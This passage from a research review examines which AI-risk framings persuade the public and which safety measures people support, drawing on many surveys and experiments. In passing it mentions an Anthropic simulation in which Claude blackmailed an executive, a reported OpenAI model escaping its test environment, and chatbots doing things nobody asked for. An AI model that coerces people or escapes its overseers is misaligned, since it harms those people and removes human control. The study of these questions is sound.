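Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance differences between participants are a smaller problem than having only three sentences to represent each theme. One mental health message, in which someone said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, scored so low that it pulled down the average for its theme, which would otherwise have been zero. Three different sentences about extinction might also have raised or lowered that theme's score. Scores for the messages about children varied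 least, so that theme's high average depends less on the choice of wording.

None of the six themes was unreliability, so the test can't show whether people would rank a message about invented facts or failed products above one about extinction. It also covers loss of control only in its extreme form, the end of humanity, and a message about a system that deceives its overseers might score differently.

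Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues take the danger of extinction seriously, but they recommend that campaigners start with everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to win rules, such as mandatory testing before release, that would also guard against catastrophe. The ranking supports this strategy, but the people who favor it also chose the messages.

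### Three explanations for the low rank of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilize people. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs, and may play down or reject the message that reminded them.

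People also underestimate exponential growth. In an old story, a ruler agrees to pay for the game of chess with one grain on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on, without realizing that the last square alone will need more than nine quintillion grains. Warnings about AI often assume that AI will help to build better AI, which will improve the next version even faster. This feels unrealistic to people who expect steady progress.

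The remaining explanation is that people remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives. Most people have had a job or known a lonely teenager, so they can relate to risks involving these more easily than to an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

The MaxDiff test didn't directly examine any of these explanations. The researchers didn't measure how anxious participants were about death or how well they understood exponential growth, and they didn't vary how personal a message was while keeping its subject the same. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred that the theories apply to AI, without direct experimental evidence.

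The results fit some explanations better than others. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too, yet they beat messages about inequality. In the Zurich experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe also made readers more inclined to believe in it, which is hard to reconcile with defensive rejection. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss another counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted a nuclear war and affected public opinion. They reply that viewers knew the images of Hiroshima and that many had lived through World War II. This reply relies on personal reference and implies that a frightening message about mass death can work when people can picture the event.

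Personal reference fits the ranking best, though not perfectly. People without children ranked the messages about children second, and participants over 65 responded strongly to messages about jobs, although many of them must have retired. They may have been thinking of their children's careers, but if "personal" includes the lives of relatives, it is hard to say which topics the theory rules out.

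Google searches offer some further support. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and barely changed during the British summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had been talking to a chatbot, became national news. The timing suggests one family's story made more people curious about regulation than years of warnings had. But the amount of news coverage also affects how much people search, and someone who looks up AI regulation may not support it.

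### An argument about AI's errors

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, did test an argument about errors, but respondents rated the arguments rather than ranking them. Between July 30 and August 7, 2025, 1,202 adults considered a proposal to require testing of AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. They read five arguments for the proposal and five against it, and said how convincing they found each one. The arguments in favor scored as follows.

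| Argument for testing | Very or somewhat convincing | Very convincing |
|---|---|---|
| AI programs have made errors that caused widespread harm | 84% | 47% |
| Companies have used AI to harm their customers on purpose | 82% | 45% |
| Companies cut corners on safety in pursuit of profit | 84% | 40% |
| Government should prevent harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | 39% |
| Many AI programs are biased | 77% | 33% |

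The totals in the middle column are too close to distinguish the arguments well. Ratings often have this problem because participants can call every argument convincing. The share who said "very convincing" is more informative. By that measure, the argument about errors led the argument about bias by 14 points, far more than chance would explain, but its lead over the argument about companies harming customers was too small to be meaningful.

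The gap between errors and bias is further evidence that they don't belong in a single category, but it may partly reflect how concretely each argument described harm to people. The argument about errors described a program that state governments used to detect unemployment fraud. It wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom lost their wages and then their homes. The argument about bias mentioned a loan program that rejected minorities, older people and women more often than human loan officers did, but it didn't describe anyone's losses.

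Participants also rated arguments for a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control, and between 74% and 81% found these convincing, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One argument was that the risk of such weapons getting out of control is too high. An argument about losing control can therefore convince most people, at least when it concerns a weapon they can picture.

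These figures can't show whether errors or loss of control makes the stronger case, because the arguments supported different proposals. The briefing that participants read before rating anything also favored the argument about errors. It stated that AI programs had already given incorrect information and made flawed decisions. It described systems beyond human control as a fear of some experts that others thought exaggerated, and called this kind of concern "long term or hypothetical."

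### Quotations and campaign videos

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked voters whether they agreed with five quotations from public figures, shown in random order without the speakers' names. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, in a national sample and in six states, for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws.

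Nationally, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work", and 44% agreed with Senator Hawley's claim that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Three optimistic quotations drew less agreement. 38% agreed with a passage on scientific progress by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and 35% with a call to cut red tape by David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. When the investor Marc Andreessen called AI possibly the best thing civilization has ever created, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed.

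The pope's lead is weak evidence about risk messages, because his sentence asks for conscientious engineers, which few people would oppose. Hawley's is the only one of the five quotations that describes a harm, and the harm is an everyday one. None of the quotations concerns errors or loss of control.

Agreement with a message also tends to reflect what people already thought. Toscano and Stone note that 29% of voters called AI intriguing or exciting, close to the 32% who agreed with the Andreessen quotation, and take this as a sign that participants were paying attention. The similar percentages also suggest that the quotation mostly identified people who already liked AI.

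Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* describes experiments on more than 1,000 short videos, run between January 2025 and March 2026, that measured how much each video raised support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI raised it more than videos on other topics. The publication also draws on a separate survey of 6,594 people from March 11, 2026, which asked for opinions and tested no messages. In that survey, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI.

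These experiments have the advantage of measuring changes in opinion, not just ratings. But the opinion concerned a political party, and a video can win votes for Democrats without increasing support for safety testing. The sample script also warned that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promised a guaranteed job, free health care and protection from losing their homes, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. Viewers who moved toward the Democrats may have been responding to promises such as free health care rather than to the warning.

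ITIF, a technology think tank that has argued against precautionary rules for AI, objected in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the 75% figure has no credible basis. It also criticized the opinion survey for false choices, such as one between helping workers who lose their jobs and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. That criticism is fair, because many people might want to help workers without limiting profits. If viewers believed the false job figure, the experiment shows the effect of an exaggeration, and an honest script might have a smaller effect.

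### Why a compelling message may change few minds

The Maryland survey shows that people who find a message convincing may not adopt its position. Each of the five arguments against testing convinced between 59% and 69% of participants. The most convincing one warned that federal officials could insert their own biases into the tests. Only 20% ultimately opposed the proposal, so nearly half of all participants found that argument convincing and still supported testing.

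People often find a message compelling because they already agree with it, so the ceiling effect matters for ratings and rankings too. The most popular message in a test could be the one that most closely matches what the audience already believes.

Some evidence supports using ratings. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. This means that differences in ratings account for about 17% of the differences in attitudes. The meta-analysis concludes that ratings are useful for planning campaigns.

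But this correlation is across people, and a campaigner has to choose between messages. Suppose 500 people read a message about jobs, another 500 read one about extinction, and 70% of each group would support mandatory testing without any message. In both groups, the people who rate their message highly are also the most supportive of testing, so ratings and support are correlated. The jobs message averages 7 out of 10 but raises support only to 71%, because it repeats a familiar worry. The extinction message averages 5 out of 10 but raises support to 75%, because some readers had never considered the danger. A campaigner who relied on ratings would choose the less persuasive message.

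The ranking also depends on participants' predictions of what would make them act, and people predict their own behavior badly. In the jobs experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more people said they would sign a petition than signed one, and the warning about job losses had no detectable effect on their willingness to sign. Jobs was the highest-scoring theme for Trippenbach and colleagues, and their focus groups suggest why such a warning might not lead people to act. Participants cared deeply about losing work but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

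### Would people give the same ranking now?

Advocates of extinction warnings could object that the ranking is out of date. Participants answered in October 2025, when no AI system was widely seen as having escaped its developers' control. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that focus groups in summer 2026 took catastrophic risks much more seriously after hearing about a real case of an OpenAI model escaping its test environment.

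The theory of personal reference supports this objection. If messages about extinction ranked last because people had no experience to connect them with, real incidents should make them more compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues also accept that events affect the scores. They suggest that inflation and living costs strengthened the messages about jobs, and that worries about global security strengthened those about weapons.

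However, a message about extinction that became more plausible would rise in the ranking only if it gained more than the messages about jobs and children, and both topics are still in the news. Blue Rose Research found in March 2026 that 56% of people were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. People can also find a message plausible without thinking it calls for a signature or a phone call. The October 2025 ranking is therefore reasonable evidence that everyday harms were an easier way to start a conversation then, but weak evidence that warnings about loss of control are still the least compelling.

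## Which safety measures does each framing support?

Each framing gives a reason for different safety measures, but there is little evidence that hearing one makes people prefer the measures it supports. Most Americans support nearly every measure pollsters describe to them, whichever danger it addresses. In the clearest test of a misuse framing, reading about deceptive uses of AI made people more willing to halt AI development altogether, which advocates usually justify by the danger of losing control of AI.

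### What follows from each framing

A person who sees AI mainly as unreliable has reason to want the protections that exist against other faulty products. Companies would have to measure how often a system makes mistakes, auditors would check whether it treats some groups worse than others, and people it harmed could sue. Regulators could keep it out of hospitals or courts until it worked well enough. These measures suit harms that happen one case at a time, because somebody can notice the mistake, stop it and pay for the harm.

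Accuracy tests do little against misuse. A chatbot that gave a terrorist accurate instructions for making a pathogen would pass such a test, and its accuracy would make it more dangerous. Someone worried about misuse has more reason to want access controls, such as verifying customers' identities and refusing certain requests, and security rules to stop thieves or hostile governments from copying the system.

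If the danger is that a system will escape human control, the more relevant measures include tests for deception before release, the power to shut systems down, and a pause in development if nobody can show that the next system is controllable. International agreements also matter more, since a country that paused alone could still be harmed by a system built elsewhere. Vetting customers won't help much, and liability matters less because no court could compensate people for human extinction.

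No single policy addresses all the everyday harms of AI. Job losses are a reason for retraining programs or taxes on automation, while a chatbot that harms teenagers is a reason for age limits.

All four framings support mandatory testing before release, but each calls for different tests. The framing lawmakers have in mind could therefore affect what a test covers even if it does not change how many people want testing.

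Some measures also compete with each other. In its 2025 survey about testing AI that makes important decisions, the Program for Public Consultation presented liability as an argument against testing, on the grounds that existing laws already hold companies responsible if an AI program causes harm. The argument convinced 62% of participants. Someone who worries only about ordinary errors could reasonably settle for lawsuits after the fact, but someone who fears a catastrophe could not.

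### Forced choices between policies

When pollsters ask about each measure separately, people can support all of them, but a forced-choice question makes them pick between two. In June 2026, 1,007 likely voters answered several forced-choice questions for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
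| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The mandatory standards would have made companies build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons and to prevent AI from evading human control. The standards combine a misuse framing with a loss-of-control framing, and the institute's description mentions no protection against errors or bias. The 78% therefore doesn't show which danger voters had in mind, or whether they would have chosen accuracy standards as readily.

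The results also depend on which options were compared. Under the no-regulation option, only users were responsible for illegal activity, a more extreme position than many opponents of strict rules hold. The ban applied only to systems more powerful than today's, and only until research proved them safe. The ban lost heavily to standards but easily beat no regulation, so much of its support probably came from people who wanted some kind of rule.

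Questions about local data centers showed the same pattern. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose a ban. When the alternative was data centers with safety rules and job protections, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated data centers.

The AI Policy Institute calls its research independent, but it advocates regulation and wrote the questions. In 2023 it had the polling firm YouGov repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and the results were close. This is some evidence that the institute's panel is sound, but because the wording was the same, it can't rule out that the wording favored regulation. The institute did publish the full text of every question.

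Support was highest for measures associated with loss of control. Among likely voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, while 6% disagreed. In addition, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Respondents were only asked whether they agreed or disagreed with each statement, and people tend to agree with statements that mention no drawbacks. Respondents also weren't told how the off switch would work. It could mean controls on specialized chips, a company's power to cut off customers' access, or a way to disconnect a data center. Support for any one of these might be lower.

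Measures against misuse had somewhat less support, especially among Democrats. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favor export controls on AI (72% vs. 61%), cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% vs. 65%) and government testing for national-security risks (65% vs. 56%). Democrats were slightly more likely to want the off switch (88% vs. 83%). The sample included only about 340 Republicans, so most of these gaps could easily be due to chance. Still, a security argument may suit Republicans better.

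### Safety against competition with China

Opponents of strict rules often argue that such rules would let China overtake the United States, an objection that applies most strongly to pauses. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it.

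Swartz doesn't give the percentages, so the size of the majority is unclear. The question was also about stricter rules in general, and some people who would accept a slower pace might still oppose a complete stop. Respondents do care about the competition, since a majority in the firm's March 2025 survey supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's progress.

### Similar support for very different measures

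In a single survey reported in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), support varied little across six proposals. It should have varied considerably if people matched measures to the dangers they feared most.

| Proposal | In favor | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI programs that make important decisions before anyone uses them | 79% | Unreliability |
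| Audit such programs already in use and make companies fix problems | 78% | Unreliability |
| Make companies tell the government how they trained them | 74% | Unreliability |
| Label deepfakes | 80% | Misuse |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | Misuse |
| Seek a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control | 74% | Loss of control |

The matches between framings and proposals are approximate. The tests before release would have covered protection against hackers as well as bias and compliance with the law, and a country might want a weapons treaty because it fears an enemy's weapons more than its own. Even so, support for the six proposals differs by at most six points. In an earlier survey, conducted in 2024, the Program for Public Consultation found that the 3,610 registered voters it polled also favored an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects.

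Participants in summer 2026 focus groups supported six safety measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Perhaps most people want the government to do something about AI and will accept any reasonable proposal. If so, advocates may not need a framing that logically fits their bill. But polls that let people support every measure can't show which one they would put first.

### A choice experiment in seven countries

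In their seven-country experiment in December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between complete proposals that varied in purpose (safety or innovation), in who was in charge and in whether the rules were national or international. Each participant saw nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They combined the features at random, so proposals that put safety first were as likely as the others to involve governments or to apply internationally.

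The 12-point advantage of safety over innovation understates people's preference for safety. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so people's choices could not show which purpose they preferred. Where the purposes differed, people must have picked the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

The other features mattered much less. Involving governments instead of firms, or applying a rule internationally instead of nationally, raised a proposal's chances by about 3 points each. The preference for safety varied widely between countries, from about 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany and 17 in the United States to only 3 in India and 1 in China, where it was not statistically significant. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, which is a disadvantage for advocates trying to build support for a treaty there.

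Some preferences depended on how people would use AI. The advantage of international rules was 5 points for warfare and about 2 for the workplace and policing. Participants preferred government rules to company rules in policing and warfare but not in the workplace. These small differences suggest that the kind of danger can affect which rules people want.

### Does seeing AI as unpredictable lead to safety rules?

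Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked participants to rate how predictable AI's consequences for society were, on a scale from 1 to 7. As the researchers expected, people on the unpredictable side of the midpoint preferred safety over innovation more strongly.

People who found AI unpredictable were slightly less likely to agree that it requires regulation, while people who saw it as a risk were slightly more likely to agree. The correlations were −0.07 and 0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both are very weak, but with more than 14,000 participants, neither is likely to be due to chance.

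Distrust might explain the contrast. People who saw AI as unpredictable also had less confidence in their governments (−0.25) and in technology companies (−0.27), so they may have wanted safety but doubted that anyone would write good rules. Differences between countries could also explain it, because the correlations pool all seven countries. Chinese participants, for instance, were both the most optimistic about AI and among the most supportive of regulating it.

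Respondents who find AI's consequences unpredictable may fear that systems will turn against their developers, rather than think AI is unreliable. The result is therefore weak evidence about an unreliability framing.

### Perceived risk and stronger rules

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, compared support for softer and stronger measures among 1,099 American adults surveyed between May and July 2023. The softer measures were public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The stronger ones were bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

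Participants rated how far they agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that it might harm them personally, people in the United States, or future generations. Perceived risk was the average of these four ratings. People who saw more risk were more supportive of both slowing AI and bans. After adjusting for trust, age, politics and other characteristics, a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived risk went with increases of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for bans. On the survey's seven-point scales, a person who rated the risk about 1.6 points higher would typically be about 0.8 points more supportive of slowing AI and 1 point more supportive of bans.

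The stronger link with bans may partly come from how the questions were worded. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which would raise their scores on both risk and bans. This habit would have less effect on scores for slowing AI, because agreeing with one of those three statements lowered the score. Three of the four risk statements also didn't say how AI would do harm, so the study can't distinguish people who feared extinction from people who feared losing their jobs.

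People who had less trust in chatbots, robots and other AI systems were more supportive of slowing AI (by 0.18 standard deviations) and of banning its most advanced forms (by 0.16). If calling AI unreliable lowers trust, it might therefore increase support even for strong measures. But people can also distrust a chatbot because they think it might manipulate them, so the link between distrust and support may not come from concerns about reliability.

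Vesely and Kim (2024), in *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, surveyed 2,864 people in Germany and Spain in September 2023. More than 60% in each country supported "much stricter" oversight of the safety of commercial AI research. People who expected AI to replace more workers in their occupation were slightly less supportive of this, although the link was only marginally significant in Spain after adjusting for other characteristics.

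Vesely and Kim suggest that these people may have wanted laws that dealt directly with job losses, or may have thought that safety rules would make employers trust AI and adopt it faster. The first explanation fits the earlier experiment by Battiston and colleagues, in which more people chose a tax on robots after a warning about jobs than after an optimistic message. Both results suggest that advocates of safety testing can't assume that people will support it because they fear for their jobs.

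### A message about misuse and support for a ban

Correlations can't show whether a message changes which measures people want. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) tested this with a misuse framing in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*. In June 2024 they randomly divided 1,985 Americans into four groups. One read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, for example by faking videos or impersonating candidates. A second read about campaigns using AI for office work, a third about campaigns using it to reach voters, and a control group read nothing.

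Among participants who had read about deception, 38% agreed that developers should immediately pause work on powerful AI systems, compared with 29% of the control group. The 95% confidence interval for this nine-point difference runs from about 3 to 15 points. Those who had read about deception were also more supportive of stricter oversight of AI in elections and of putting safety ahead of innovation.

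The logical remedy for fake campaign videos is a rule about them, and stopping all powerful AI goes much further. Jungherr and colleagues found that the text also made people feel they had less control over their own lives, which might explain why the reaction spread beyond elections. They worry that such broad demands could lead to laws that block useful AI without stopping the deception.

Participants could support both a halt and narrower measures, so the experiment doesn't show whether they prefer a halt. When voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll could choose standards instead of a ban on more powerful AI, the ban lost by a wide margin. Many of the additional supporters of a halt might have accepted labels on deepfakes instead if the researchers had offered that choice.

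In a follow-up experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, the effect depended on participants' politics. Among Democrats, 28% of the control group wanted a halt, and the share was significantly higher among those who read about deception by either party. Among Republicans, 39% of the control group wanted a halt.

### Evidence for each framing and measure

In the table, "experiment" means researchers tested a message with that framing in a survey experiment and reported its effect on support for that kind of measure. "Correlation only" means they compared people who already held a related belief. "Untested" means neither kind of result appears to be available.

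Some of the correlations match the framings only loosely. Those for unreliability use distrust of AI and the belief that its consequences are unpredictable. Those for loss of control use perceived unpredictability and the risk score by Bullock and colleagues, which combined extinction with other harms. The FrameWorks Institute did not publish the policy results from its messages about flawed data. The Program for Public Consultation showed everyone the same arguments for testing, so its survey can't show which argument increased support.

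| Measure | Unreliability | Misuse | Loss of control | Everyday harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy tests and bias audits | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Liability for harm | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Limits on particular uses | Untested | Experiment | Untested | Untested |
| Access controls and security rules | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Shutdown powers | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
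| Pre-release evaluation and safety oversight | Untested | Untested | Untested | Correlation only |
| Pauses and bans | Correlation only | Experiment | Correlation only | Correlation only |
| International agreements | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Rules that put safety ahead of innovation | Correlation only | Experiment | Correlation only | Correlation only |
| Robot taxes and environmental rules | Untested | Untested | Untested | Experiment |

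## Does calling AI unreliable make people less worried about powerful AI?

No published experiment appears to answer this question directly. Such an experiment would randomly assign people to read that AI is either incompetent or dangerously capable, then measure how much they fear losing control of it. The closest evidence suggests that a minority of people take comfort in AI's mistakes. Overall, people who distrust AI tend to fear it more. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it can't show how reading about AI's errors affects people's fears.

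### Two opposite effects

A message that AI invents facts could reduce worry by lowering perceived capability, as Casey Newton feared.

The same message could increase worry by making AI seem hard to control. The company that built the chatbot didn't want it to invent court rulings but couldn't prevent it. A reader may then doubt that the company could stop a stronger system from doing something worse. *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs about AI, allowed for both reactions. It predicted that people would feel threatened by AI that seems highly intelligent, and also by AI that seems opaque, whose behavior is harder to predict and control.

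A hypothetical example shows how the two effects can cancel out. Suppose a man thinks there is a 0.6 chance that AI will become highly capable, and a 0.3 chance that people will lose control of it if it does. He therefore puts the overall chance of losing control of highly capable AI at 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. He then reads about the invented court rulings.

| What he concludes | Chance of high capability | Chance of losing control if AI is highly capable | Overall chance |
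|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| AI is weaker than he thought | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Companies can't control AI | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

If he draws both conclusions, his overall estimate stays at 0.18 even though he has changed his mind twice. A survey that measured only how worried he was would wrongly suggest that the article had no effect on him.

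The effect also depends on what people already believe. Suppose a woman also puts the chance of high capability at 0.6, but puts the chance that people would then lose control at 0.9. Her overall estimate of the risk is the product, 0.54. Becoming certain about the loss of control would raise it only to 0.60, while halving her estimate of AI's capability would lower it to 0.27. Messages about errors may therefore be most likely to reassure the people who are already most alarmed.

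People rarely multiply probabilities like this, and their fear doesn't follow probabilities closely. But the example helps explain why AI may differ from other dangerous technologies. Lundgren and Tallberg compare opinion on AI with opinion on nuclear energy, which is very sensitive to events such as the Fukushima disaster. People don't see a reactor accident as a sign that nuclear power is too weak to be dangerous, so it mainly changes how well they think the technology can be controlled. People still disagree about how powerful AI is, so a failure can also change their beliefs about its power.

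### People who think AI is too weak to be dangerous

Some people do reason as Newton feared. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults on Prolific about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, with some explanations fitting more than one.

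| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

About 17 people, or 1.5% of everyone surveyed, said AI couldn't cause harm. Most of the published examples from this group mention AI's lack of consciousness or emotion, and none mention its mistakes.

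Some people who said that AI was not yet a threat cited its mistakes. One could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably and inferred that the danger was not close. Another thought that "hallucinations", the false statements chatbots make, would probably keep AI from ever being in a position to cause extinction directly. At most 27% of those who disagreed, or about 8% of everyone surveyed, said that AI was incapable or not yet a threat, and some of them expected it to become dangerous later.

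The survey could understate how many people are less worried because AI makes mistakes. Rethink Priorities analyzed explanations only from people who disagreed with the statement, so it would have missed anyone who had become less worried but still agreed. Doubts about AI may also be more common in the wider public, since 21% of Americans told Pew Research Center in 2025 that people had made AI a bigger deal than it really is. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know the reasons for their opinions and may justify them afterwards.

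The 8.8% who trusted people to keep control are a more promising audience for a message about errors. Several argued that AI can do only what humans program it to do. One thought companies clearly had exact control over their systems because they had filtered out illegal and sexual content. A chatbot that keeps inventing facts against its developers' wishes is evidence against this belief, so hearing about it could make these people more worried.

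In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do. Only 25.6% said that it can distinguish true from false, and 22.3% that it makes the right decisions without human supervision. Most Americans would therefore learn little from being told that AI makes mistakes. Many more people would be surprised to learn that it does things nobody asked for.

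Doubts about AI's future could affect policy even if they are uncommon. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a study of the Swedish public's predictions, raises the possibility that governments will invest too little in long-term safety if people think transformative AI is unlikely. People who said they knew more about AI were less likely to be in the study's skeptical group.

### Distrust and fear tend to go together

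A German survey suggests that doubting AI does not generally comfort people, since those with a low opinion of it were, if anything, more afraid. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people. They used a Bayesian network, which maps which answers depend on which others and estimates how the answer to one question changes the likely answers to the rest.

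Overall, 40% strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. The table shows how this share varied with people's views on three other statements.

| Statement | Strongly disagree | Somewhat disagree | Somewhat agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will spread more misinformation | 19% | 22% | 29% | 56% |
| AI will make everyday life easier | 64% | 43% | 23% | 23% |
| AI will produce content indistinguishable from human work | 44% | 26% | 26% | 50% |

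People who strongly believed that AI would spread misinformation were almost three times as likely as those who strongly disagreed to have a strong fear of uncontrollable AI. This fits the theory that people see a technology that behaves badly as hard to control. But the misinformation question also covers deliberate propaganda, so it may partly measure fear of misuse.

The people who saw the least use for AI in everyday life were the most afraid, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that skepticism about AI makes people less worried. But people who see little use for AI may not doubt its capabilities, since someone could expect AI to make life harder because it will be powerful.

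The statement that AI would match human work comes closest to measuring perceived capability. Fear was high among people who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with it, but much lower among those with milder views. One possible explanation is that the first group fears AI because it is so able and the second because it is so crude. Another is that some people choose the strongest answer to every question, which could also account for part of the link between misinformation and fear.

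The survey can't show that believing AI spreads misinformation causes fear of uncontrollable AI. In the network that Cremaschi and colleagues estimated, the arrow runs from that fear to beliefs about misinformation, although such an arrow doesn't establish a cause either. Fear of uncontrollable AI barely predicted whether someone wanted legal requirements for AI, since 90% did. It was much more closely linked to whether people thought the European Union's rules were strict enough. Among those with the strongest fear, 48% said they were not, compared with about 15% of those who were not afraid.

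In an American survey from the same summer, Bullock and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI systems less tended to think AI more dangerous (a correlation of −0.43). A one-standard-deviation drop in trust went with 0.39 standard deviations more support for bans, or 0.16 after the researchers controlled for perceived risk. Distrust may therefore increase support for bans partly by making AI seem more dangerous, but fear of AI may also have led people to distrust it.

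Learning about errors can reduce trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of how users react to chatbots' false statements, 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust. Some first learned of the problem from an example in the survey, and one of them wondered about giving up ChatGPT altogether. But these people didn't necessarily become more afraid of powerful AI, since a person can stop relying on a chatbot's answers without ever thinking about whether its successors could escape human control.

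These correlations support a common argument that worries about AI reinforce each other. According to this argument, a new reason to fear AI rarely makes old ones seem weaker, so a campaign about errors should help a campaign about loss of control. The four ratings that Bullock and colleagues averaged to measure perceived risk were consistent enough to imply an average correlation of about 0.65 between them. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, warnings about catastrophe did not consistently lower concern about other harms.

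The argument works best for harms that don't suggest AI is incapable, such as deepfakes and job losses. A story about errors gives readers a reason to fear AI and a reason to dismiss it, so evidence about other worries may not apply to errors. The correlations could also come from a general dislike of AI. People who dislike it may agree with every criticism, even if hearing one would not make them believe another.

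### The nearest experiments

The most relevant experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes what people think of it. It did not vary how competent AI was said to be. Critics such as Emily Bender object to words like "hallucination" because they imply that software perceives things, and many critics blame such language for hype. If human-like wording makes AI seem more able, plainer wording should make it seem less able and perhaps less frightening.

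Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 Americans without a computer science background on Prolific and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages. Four of the packets explained either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products, with a human-like version and a plain version for each topic. For example, the human-like text on language models said that nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain text said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

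The fifth packet, which the researchers called Doomsday, contained excerpts from three published articles: the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive.

The table shows the average change on three of the study's five-point scales. Higher scores mean more agreement that people may lose control of AI, more confidence in safety testing, and a more positive view of AI's effect on society.

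| Packet | Readers | Loss of control | Safety testing | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

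Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be if a text had an effect with how probable they would be if it had none. They counted a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong evidence. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect of human-like wording on 12 of 13 measures, with factors between about 4 and 9. The factor was 7.1 for loss of control and 8.2 for AI's effect on society. The results were inconclusive for whether AI will match human teachers, and for loss of control when the researchers looked only at language models.

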